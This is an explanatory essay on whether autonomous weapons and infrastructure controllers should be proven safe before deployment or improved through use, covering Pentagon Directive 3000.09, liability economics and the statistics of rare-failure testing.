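# Testing autonomous weapons and infrastructure before deployment, or learning from their use

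## What the dispute is about, and the Pentagon's rules

People who build, buy and regulate dangerous machines disagree about how to find their faults. When a phone app has a fault, users complain, the company patches it, and most people lose only a little time, but a fault in an armed drone's target-recognition software may kill someone before anybody notices it, and that person probably had no say in buying the drone. Some hold that makers must show an autonomous weapon, or an autonomous controller of an essential service, to be safe before it is deployed, because complaints, lawsuits and lost sales correct faults too late or never. Others, including the Pentagon's present leadership, answer that delay is the greater danger and that contests and combat are the best test.

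Three terms recur throughout the argument. An *autonomous system* is a machine that, once someone has switched it on, chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one, such as a driverless taxi. In a *cyber-physical system*, software senses and controls physical equipment, as in a power plant where a program reads the temperatures and opens the valves. A *kinetic platform* is a vehicle or weapon that can do harm by force, such as a missile battery. An armed drone that picks its own targets belongs to all three categories. A power plant is not a kinetic platform, but its failure can still cut off a hospital's electricity.

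Much of the harm that such machines do is an *externalised cost*, meaning that it falls on someone other than those who decided to build, sell or use them. A villager under the drone cannot return it for a refund. The faults also come in bulk. If ten thousand drones carry the same software, they carry the same mistake, and all of them may make it on the same day, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*. (The uniformity does help with the repair, since one update can fix the whole fleet. Somebody has to find the fault first.)

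### Two ways of finding faults

*Pre-deployment assurance* is evidence, gathered and judged before a system enters service, that it is acceptably safe and works as intended. The work starts with requirements, which list what the machine must do and must never do in terms a tester can check. Engineers then run the software in simulation, which is cheap and can cover thousands of situations, but only those somebody thought to model. In developmental tests, they check the real machine against the requirements. In an *operational test*, the kind of people who will use the machine try it in realistic conditions, which can reveal problems the designers never encounter because they know the machine too well.

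The maker may assemble all this into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Somebody independent should then judge it. For major American weapons, that job belongs to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the *operational test office*). Congress created the office in 1983 so that the programmes building the weapons would not evaluate their own work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff in 2025. Some industries instead use *self-certification*, in which the maker, rather than a regulator, declares that the product meets the standard.

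Assurance also includes *built-in safeguards*, functions inside the machine that limit or stop dangerous behaviour while it operates. In *runtime assurance*, engineers pair a complex controller that they cannot fully check with a simple monitor that they have verified. The monitor takes control before the machine crosses a safety limit. *Autonomous Systems*, a web page on testing from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, lists runtime assurance and continuous testing among the practices for a guidebook that the Pentagon's developmental testers hoped to publish in 2024. The testers said their reason was the new difficulties that come with taking human operators out of military systems.

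*Market-driven testing* means releasing a system, then fixing, keeping or dropping it based on sales, losses, complaints, lawsuits or results in use. It has three main forms. Under release and recall, the maker sells the product and repairs or withdraws it when enough people report harm. In a competition for orders, rival makers enter their machines in a contest and the buyer buys from the winners, as the Pentagon already does with drones. With feedback from combat, a unit uses the weapon against an enemy and tells the maker what went wrong, and the maker sends a new version.

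Most existing regimes require some assurance before deployment and also learn from use. American carmakers, for example, certify their own cars against federal standards and then face recalls if defects appear. Drone contests take place before purchase, so a buyer who scores safety in one is running a pre-deployment test. The dispute is about how much evidence there must be before a machine is able to hurt strangers, and who decides when there is enough.

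### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Kathleen Hicks, a later Deputy Secretary, approved a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. Neither version bans autonomous weapons or requires a human "in the loop". Many people believed that the 2012 version did, a mistake CSIS tried to correct in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 version requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command or operate the weapon, but the glossary does not define "appropriate".

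The directive distinguishes weapons mainly by who picks the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator who points a drone at one tank and lets it fly itself in has used a semi-autonomous weapon. A drone sent over a valley to attack any tank of a given model is an autonomous weapon, because under the glossary a model of tank is a general class rather than a specific group.

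The directive covers both kinds, from design to use in the field. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. An autonomous program that attacked a power grid through its control computers could therefore black out a city without coming under the directive.

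For weapons within its scope, testing is compulsory whichever purchasing route the Pentagon takes. Testers must carry out verification (did the engineers build what they specified?) and validation (does it do the job?), followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon:

- works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
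- completes its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator;
- is robust enough to keep failures, and their consequences, to a minimum.

Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, and with AI weapons they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. After the initial operational test, the operational test office directs data collection, the developers retest changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. Even the strictest American rule on autonomous weapons therefore allows learning from use, as an addition to the tests.

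The directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It assigns the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Including the mission is sensible, since a weapon that never fires would have a perfect safety record.

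### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Autonomous weapons must also win approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval requires the agreement of the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check whether the design and plans leave room for human judgment, account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and include enough testing given the harm a mistake could do. For the second approval, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The officials must then verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that crews have adequate training, that a monitoring regime is in place and that lawyers have completed their review.

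A modified weapon has to go through both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. If a maker rewrites the software every few weeks, how often it needs new approval depends largely on what counts as "substantially" different.

Several kinds of weapon escape the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
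- weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises and the targets are things rather than people;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, on the same two conditions;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to things.

The defensive exemptions exist because incoming missiles leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Exempt weapons must still be tested. The directive's wording suggests that weapons with a waiver must be too, because the clause that lets the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" does not cover the testing requirements. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative provision reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy, would amend the US Code to require notice of such waivers.

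Outsiders have almost no record from which to judge how well these rules work. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional report that gave no known case of a weapon going through the senior review in the directive's first seven years. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems. The lack of known cases might mean that the review deterred developers, that they designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, or that the reviews were secret, but the evidence does not show which.

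The evidence about the staff behind the rules is better. AI weapons must conform to the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, and the directive tasks the department's AI office with helping to turn that plan into requirements testers can check. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of this work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts remained incomplete in April, and that the responsible division had filled three of its ten posts as of February. The working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

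GAO also surveyed ten officials, each involved with one of the more than 300 AI projects under way. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, and four said the project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Ten officials are too few to represent more than 300 projects, and some of their projects were at an early stage or were not weapons. Still, the uncertainty about monitoring matters, because monitoring after deployment is what a buyer most needs to learn from use.

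### The order to revise it

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, told senators that the directive needed updating. On 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, President Trump signed an order requiring an update. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and required him to review the directive every year after that.

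Whether Hegseth met it is uncertain. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No report of a revised text seems to have appeared by early December, but the Pentagon sometimes changes important guidance quietly. In April it revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. The change became known in June, when Bloomberg News reviewed the document for a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The 2023 directive is therefore the last version that outsiders can describe with confidence, and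 it may or may not still be in force.

The presidential order also doesn't make clear whether a revision would loosen or tighten the rules. In it, the White House told the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to put AI through rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It asked for standard test methods within 120 days.

Outside the government, much of the argument has been about scope. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, regardless of which drone or missile carries out the strike. Under that definition, much of what is now treated as decision support could need review. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the existing directive as not covering specific testing protocols for AI. This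 is partly right, since the directive requires developmental and operational tests of AI weapons but leaves the detailed methods to later guidance.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

In its AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon leadership ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers and users intend. Soldiers can die because a working counter-drone weapon arrives late, just as they can when one malfunctions, and delays do not prompt accident investigations. Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, so armies have reason to hurry. But anyone ranking the two risks should have some measure of both, and a large part of the dispute is whether such measures exist.

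Hegseth put the ranking into practice in a memo on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out its terms. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Where testing indicates low or manageable risk, approvers will grant interim or conditional permission while the longer paperwork continues. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November. The memo keeps testing as the ground for approval but shifts part of the burden of proof to the official who wants to wait.

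Project Agincourt goes further. Hegseth set it up on 30 September to prepare a new military command for drones and robots. He chose Owen West, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior chief in the Navy SEALs, to lead it. On 19 October they published their principles in a letter, which MeriTalk quoted: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They added that no system would "be declared ready on paper". The plan is to connect robotics companies directly with military units and to make later orders depend on how the machines perform there.

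The letter is less of a break with pre-deployment testing than it sounds. Competitions and exercises can happen before anyone is in danger, and in the 2023 directive "fielding" means operational use as opposed to "testing, exercises, or experiments". A company could therefore enter an autonomous drone in a contest without fielding approval. Combat is operational use, even for a prototype, so senior officials must approve the weapon first unless it is exempt or has a waiver. If the directive still stands, the Pentagon can use combat results to decide which autonomous weapons to buy in quantity, but it cannot lawfully make combat their first serious test. The passages that MeriTalk quoted also concern performance, and a drone that wins a contest on hits and price can still have a rare fault that sends it after the wrong target.

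The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Hegseth announced it in a speech at Quantico, and Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of autonomous systems across the armed forces. Hegseth promised "warfighting acquisition", in which operators work with entrepreneurs in fast cycles and more of the money and decisions move close to frontline units. The latest timetable is in a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and Strasiser plan to confer with Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, send the President a nominee for its four-star commander by 7 January 2027, and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new unified command needs a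 statute, but they wrote that if Congress does not pass one, the Defense Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

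## Economic and legal theory: who pays when an autonomous system fails

A company that must pay for every accident its machine causes has good reason to look for faults before selling it, even if no regulator requires it. The company has less reason to look if other people bear most of the cost, which is common for weapons under American law. Economists have studied when each situation arises.

The standard comparison of liability and regulation comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (working paper 1983, journal article 1984). Liability makes injurers compensate their victims after an accident, while regulation imposes safety requirements whether or not an accident has happened. Liability is a large part of market-driven testing, and regulation usually means some kind of pre-deployment assurance. Shavell concluded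 that the better choice depends on four things: whether the firm or the government knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He thought society mostly chooses sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating major hazards to health and the environment.

### Knowledge, lawsuits and running costs

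Liability works well when the firm understands the risk better than the government does, because it leaves the firm to choose its own precautions. A power plant's operator, for example, knows its valves, sensors and staff better than a visiting inspector can, although it may know little about how its control system will interact with those of other plants. For an armed drone, knowledge of the risk is split between the maker, which knows the software, and the military, which knows where the drone will fly and how the enemy will try to fool it. To judge the risk to a village, they have to study the drone under those conditions, as they do in an operational test.

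Liability deters a firm less if nobody is likely to sue. When a control fault cuts off a city's electricity, most customers lose too little to justify a lawyer's fee, and they may not know whose software failed. The victims of a drone strike may live abroad and never learn whether the software picked the wrong target or an officer did. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) describes a remedy in which courts award ten times the harm if victims obtain damages in only one case in ten. This works only if the firm can pay that much.

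Liability tends to cost less to run than inspection, because courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors must check careful and careless firms alike. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that this gives negligence law, under which a court examines a firm's precautions only after harm has occurred, a built-in advantage in enforcement costs. But when lawsuits do happen, the estimates Shavell cites put legal and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Testing is also cheaper per machine for drones, since one set of tests can cover ten thousand identical units, at least until the next software update. Power plants differ more from one another, so inspectors may have to assess each one separately.

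### When the firm cannot pay

Ability to pay matters most for rare, enormous accidents. A drone maker could probably compensate the owner of one truck that its drone destroyed by mistake, but it might go bankrupt if the same fault made a thousand drones attack the wrong trucks. A power plant's control system could do comparable damage in a single accident.

If a firm has $200 million in assets and its machine has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 billion in harm, the expected harm is $5 million a year. But a court cannot collect more than the firm owns, so the firm's expected liability is $200,000 a year, or four cents for every dollar of expected harm.

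Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows. Let *x* be what the firm spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. A firm whose assets, *y*, are less than *h* will instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, if it cares only about its average costs. Suppose that each extra $1 million a year spent on testing halves the remaining risk:

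| Yearly spending on tests | Yearly chance of accident | Expected harm | Tests plus expected harm | Tests plus the firm's expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | $5m | $5m | $0.2m |
| $1m | 1 in 2,000 | $2.5m | $3.5m | $1.1m |
| $2m | 1 in 4,000 | $1.25m | $3.25m | $2.05m |
| $3m | 1 in 8,000 | $0.63m | $3.63m | $3.03m |

Society would want the firm to spend $2 million, but the firm does best by spending nothing, because even a test programme that eliminated the danger would save it only $200,000. Shavell proved more generally that under strict liability, where an injurer pays for any harm it causes, a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

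The negligence rule does better than strict liability at getting firms to test, because a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing. If courts treat $2 million of testing as proper care, a firm with assets above $2 billion will spend the full amount, since skipping the tests would cost it more on average. Under strict liability, a firm would spend that much only if its assets exceeded $4 billion. But the negligence rule requires the court to know how much testing was enough, just as a regulator would have to. Engineers may not agree on this for new kinds of autonomous software.

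Firms that cannot pay for their accidents also take on business that they should turn down. If a contract earns our firm $3 million a year before accidents, the firm will want it, even though the contract leaves society $2 million worse off without testing. Shavell points out that safety rules do not fully correct this, because a firm that follows the rules still does not pay for the accidents that remain.

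The model accounts only for money. Managers may take more care than it predicts because they fear prison or do not want to kill anyone. Owners who expect large future profits also have more to lose than the firm's present assets.

### Legal shields for weapons makers

A weapons maker can sometimes avoid paying even when it has the money. David Boyle, a Marine pilot, survived when his helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia in 1983, but drowned because he could not get out. According to Arnold & Porter's *Covering the Contractors* (2017), his father sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch and won before a jury, but an appeals court reversed the verdict.

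In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court accepted what lawyers now call the *government contractor defence*. A supplier of military equipment escapes liability under state law for a design defect if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

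These conditions fit an escape hatch better than they fit software trained on examples, because officials can approve a drawing of a hatch, but nobody can write down in advance how a target-recognition program will classify every truck it sees. A company that designs its own drone and sells it after winning a contest may therefore have a weaker defence than one that builds to a military design. The third condition covers only dangers that the supplier knows about, so a supplier that never runs a test has no bad results to disclose.

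In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), the US Supreme Court declined to expand the protection from lawsuits that *Boyle* gives military contractors. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured in a bombing at an American base in Afghanistan, accused the contractor Fluor of failing to keep track of the bomber, who worked for it. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that the justices voted six to three to let his suit proceed. The Court now reads *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government directed what the suit challenges. A drone maker that changed its targeting software without approval would have trouble meeting that standard. But Fluor was providing services, not designing a weapon, so the effect on drone makers is uncertain.

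The government is harder to sue. Under the *Feres doctrine*, named after a 1950 Supreme Court case, members of the armed forces cannot sue the United States for injuries that arise from their service. A soldier mistakenly hit by an American drone could normally claim military benefits but not damages. Foreign civilians face other barriers. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, excludes claims arising in a foreign country and claims arising from wartime combat.

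Even a plaintiff who gets past these rules may lack evidence, because the *state secrets privilege* lets the government withhold information if disclosing it would endanger national security. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it. When the report became public decades later, it described safety failings in the aircraft and contained little that looked secret.

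A commercial power plant ordinarily has none of these three protections, so its neighbours and customers can take their claims to court, though they may struggle to prove their losses or collect damages.

### Military AI as an "abnormal" technology

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that legal protection is part of a wider problem. His *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) responds to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, because institutions are slow and companies fear failure, lawsuits and regulators. They treat military AI as an exception, which Sullivan attributes to rivalry, secrecy and harms that fall on other people.

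Rivalry makes armies adopt technology early. A hospital loses little by waiting a year for better evidence about a diagnostic program, but a commander who waits may face an enemy who has already adopted the technology. Sullivan finds this reasoning in the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy. He also notes that exercises that make too little use of AI risk losing resources under the strategy, so a unit with doubts about the technology has a reason to keep quiet.

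In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the Pentagon can absorb failures no business would accept, but paying four suppliers is also a sensible way to avoid depending on one. His point is stronger for Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" programme, in which foreign companies learn from combat while Ukrainians bear the risk.

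Sullivan writes that AI tools such as Lavender and Habsora helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, though some of that increase probably reflects heavier fighting rather than better software. The laws of war require commanders to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage for each strike separately, so thousands of extra strikes can all be lawful while the total number of dead civilians rises steeply. In Shavell's terms, the problem is the amount of activity rather than the care taken each time. Testing the software would not solve it, because even a tool that never misidentified anyone would lead to more strikes.

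Secrecy makes ordinary mistakes harder to find. Sullivan observes that a judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but after an air strike often nobody can establish who the dead were, and officials may classify what they do know. He cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. People made those mistakes long before current AI, so a machine might do better, but an army that does not know whom it hit cannot tell whether the machine made fewer mistakes. Sullivan wants the law to impose duties when engineers design a system and to require stronger reviews before anyone uses it.

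### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Rivalry may also change the standard that a system has to meet. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) separate measuring a risk from deciding to accept it, drawing on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and society should decide how much risk to tolerate. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, the level of risk that people accept in daily life.

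Engineers can turn such a limit into a requirement for a particular function, often using four "safety integrity levels". At the lowest level, an emergency shut-off may fail 1% to 10% of the times the plant needs it, and at the highest, 0.001% to 0.01%. A tester can check a design against these numbers, although the highest level requires a great deal of evidence.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers, citing a race with China, have started making the decision that Starr left to society. They say developers replace failure rates for a stated use with broad tests of what a model can do, and use terms such as "safety case" without the thresholds that made those terms meaningful. Officials may then approve a system because the paperwork looks familiar. Khlaaf and West think this could weaken the armed forces it is meant to help by giving them unreliable systems that an enemy can hack. They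 also note that the United States developed its nuclear risk thresholds during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not by itself force a country to drop them.

Much of their evidence comes from developers' documents and government plans, which show a change in vocabulary more clearly than any rise in accidents. They also write mainly about large general-purpose models, whereas many drones use narrower software. They reject average human performance as a threshold because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. That seems too strict when the alternative is a tired soldier who also misidentifies people. Their complaint about missing thresholds does apply to Directive 3000.09, which gives no figure for "sufficient confidence", so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has lowered its standard.

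### Where markets, contracts and regulators can work

The case for market-driven testing is fairly strong when faults hurt the buyer. An army whose drones miss their targets loses ground and soldiers. It also buys repeatedly and employs engineers who can compare products. Shavell notes that customers who know the risks a product poses to them pay less for dangerous products, so makers have a reason to improve them even without lawsuits. This should work well for accuracy, range and resistance to jamming during a long war. It works less well in peacetime, when no enemy is exposing the faults, and for rare malfunctions that injure the army's own troops. Even an expert buyer needs a source of information about such malfunctions, and the official who chose the drone is seldom among those it could injure.

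It works badly for civilians under the drone. Their deaths can hurt an army by angering allies or driving people to join the enemy, but often only later and only if people find out who was responsible. A contract could make the maker pay a penalty for each mistaken strike, but the army would have to want such a clause and admit the mistakes, and the victims would not necessarily gain a claim. *Hencely* may help a little. Bloomberg Law expected contractors to reconsider their approach to risk and their prices after the ruling, and a higher price would show the Pentagon part of the cost before it bought. But that price will include harm to foreign villagers only if they have a realistic chance of winning in court.

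For a power plant, insurance can do much more. Suppose the law requires the firm in the table to insure against the full $5 billion. If the insurer charges exactly the expected harm, the premium is $5 million with no testing and $1.25 million with $2 million of testing. Spending $2 million on testing now cuts the firm's premium by $3.75 million, so its interests match society's. Few firms in its position would buy this cover voluntarily, because most of the premium would pay for losses they could otherwise leave to the victims.

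Compulsory insurance can weaken a company's incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe how careful it is. Shavell gives the example of a utility that has $200 million in assets and must carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the premium will not reflect the training. The utility then has less reason to train them than it had without insurance, when its own $200 million was at risk. Insurers can check whether a plant has a shut-off valve much more easily than whether its software will work properly in an unusual emergency. They would probably need independent test results or a safety case to set the premium properly, so insurance would still depend on pre-deployment assurance. Large companies have more of their own money at stake, as Boeing's losses after two 737 MAX crashes showed, but a small software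 supplier may have little to lose.

Regulators often know less than the firms they oversee, and firms can *capture* them, getting them to serve the industry instead of the public. The risk of capture is greater with weapons because the Pentagon both buys the weapons and judges them, and officials who want a weapon on schedule may have power over those who test it. Capture can also affect contests if companies competing for orders help write the scoring rules.

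These objections are strongest when the possible harm is modest, the technology changes quickly, and firms can pay for the damage they cause. Courts can then deal with the few accidents that occur, probably at lower cost. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* extends the argument to very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing rules for all of them would be slow and expensive. But rarity is a poor reason to rely on courts if the harm is enormous and the firm cannot pay. If 1,000 plants each had our firm's 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of a $5 billion accident, the expected harm would be $5 billion a year. Inspecting every plant at $100,000 each would cost $100 million a year, so the inspections would pay for themselves if they prevented 2% of that harm.

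Regulation and liability can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that regulators do not know each firm's risk and that some of those who cause harm are never sued or cannot pay. In his model, neither system alone produced the right level of safety, and using both was generally better. For a power plant, regulators could require a minimum set of tests before operation, while lawsuits and insurance give the owner a reason to do more. Civilians near a battlefield can rarely rely on lawsuits or insurance, so their safety depends much more on what the military checks before it sends a drone.

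## Statistical theory: how much use it takes to show that a system is safe

Insurers, courts and generals need to know roughly how often a machine fails before they can judge whether it is safe enough. The obvious way to find out is to use it many times and count the failures, but when failures are rare this takes far more use than most people expect.

### The basic formula

Suppose a drone has probability *p* of attacking friendly troops by mistake in each engagement, and that engagements are independent. The chance that it completes *n* engagements without this mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the drone has a 37% chance of completing 100 engagements without the mistake, so such a record is weak evidence that *p* is below 1%. The chance of completing 300 without it is only 5%.

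A tester who wants confidence *C* that the failure rate is no worse than *p* has to continue until a drone with exactly that rate would have had at most a 1 − *C* chance of a clean record. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C* for *n* gives:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, the numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so the tester needs roughly 3/*p* uses without a failure.

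*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that this particular drone has a 95% chance of being safe, because that also depends on how likely the drone was to be safe before testing.

| System | Failure rate to rule out | Clean use needed at 95% confidence | How long that takes |
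|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone | 1 friendly-fire attack in 10,000 engagements | 30,000 engagements | 300 days at 100 engagements a day |
| Driverless car | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars |
| Aircraft control software | 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340 years for 1,000 aircraft |

The drone's limit is only an illustration, and a lower standard would be much easier to meet. If human crews attacked their own side once in 100 engagements, 300 engagements without such an attack would be enough to show that the drone was no worse.

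*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, uses the death rate on American roads to estimate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. It assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so the fleet could show that its rate of reported crashes is no worse than the human rate by driving 1.6 million miles without one, which would take a month. Showing that driverless cars are safer than people takes more driving than showing that they are no worse. If they killed 20% fewer people per mile, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

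Critical equipment in airliners is commonly required to fail no more than once per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also calculate that an observer who has watched a program run for a billion hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only an even chance of running for another billion without failing.

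Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Running 10,000 copies of it continuously would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

All these figures assume no failures. If the drone attacks friendly troops once during the trial, the tester needs about 47,000 engagements instead of 30,000 to support the same claim. If it does so twice, the tester needs about 63,000.

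### What a fleet finds, and how many failures it takes

Learning from use works well when failures are common and do little harm. If a drone's motor cuts out on one flight in 20, a unit that flies 60 times a day will lose about three drones on the first day. The soldiers will report the problem to the maker, who will know what to fix.

Rarer faults take longer to recognise, and the failures in the meantime may be deaths. Say the fleet makes *m* engagements a day, each with probability *p* of a friendly-fire attack. Investigators trace a fraction *d* of these attacks to the software and need *k* traced cases before they recognise a pattern. The maker then takes *T* days to fix the fault while the fleet keeps flying. The expected number of attacks before the repair is:

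*k*/*d* + *mpT*

With 10,000 engagements a day and a rate of 1 in 10,000, the fleet makes one such attack a day. If investigators trace one attack in five and need three cases, they will recognise the fault after about 15 attacks. If the fleet keeps operating during a 30-day repair, it will make another 30, for a total of about 45. Grounding the fleet as soon as investigators recognise the fault would avoid those 30, but an army in battle may be unable to do that.

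A fleet that made only 100 engagements a day would also make about 15 attacks before anyone recognised the fault, but over some four years. With a large fleet, people would recognise the fault sooner, but not after fewer failures. Fleet size does affect the number of attacks during the 30-day repair period, when the small fleet would probably make none.

The fraction that investigators can trace may be very low for weapons. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with cars. When a safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not show the braking was necessary, so analysts must reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. An analyst studying a drone strike may have to work out who was in a truck that the strike destroyed.

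Poor records also distort the statistics. Salako and Muhammad compared records that distinguish false alarms from missed dangers with records that count both as failures. They found that the less detailed records could support dangerously optimistic claims, even when analysts tried to use them cautiously. Drone records would have the same flaw if they counted an attack on friendly troops and a failure to attack an enemy as the same kind of error.

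Even with good records, progress slows as testing continues. The faults that cause failures most often tend to be fixed first, leaving ones that are harder to find and whose removal helps less. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command-and-control system whose programmers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

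Butler and Finelli found the same pattern in an experiment with a small program. Its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation standard after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd bug alone would require running the program for about 340,000 years.

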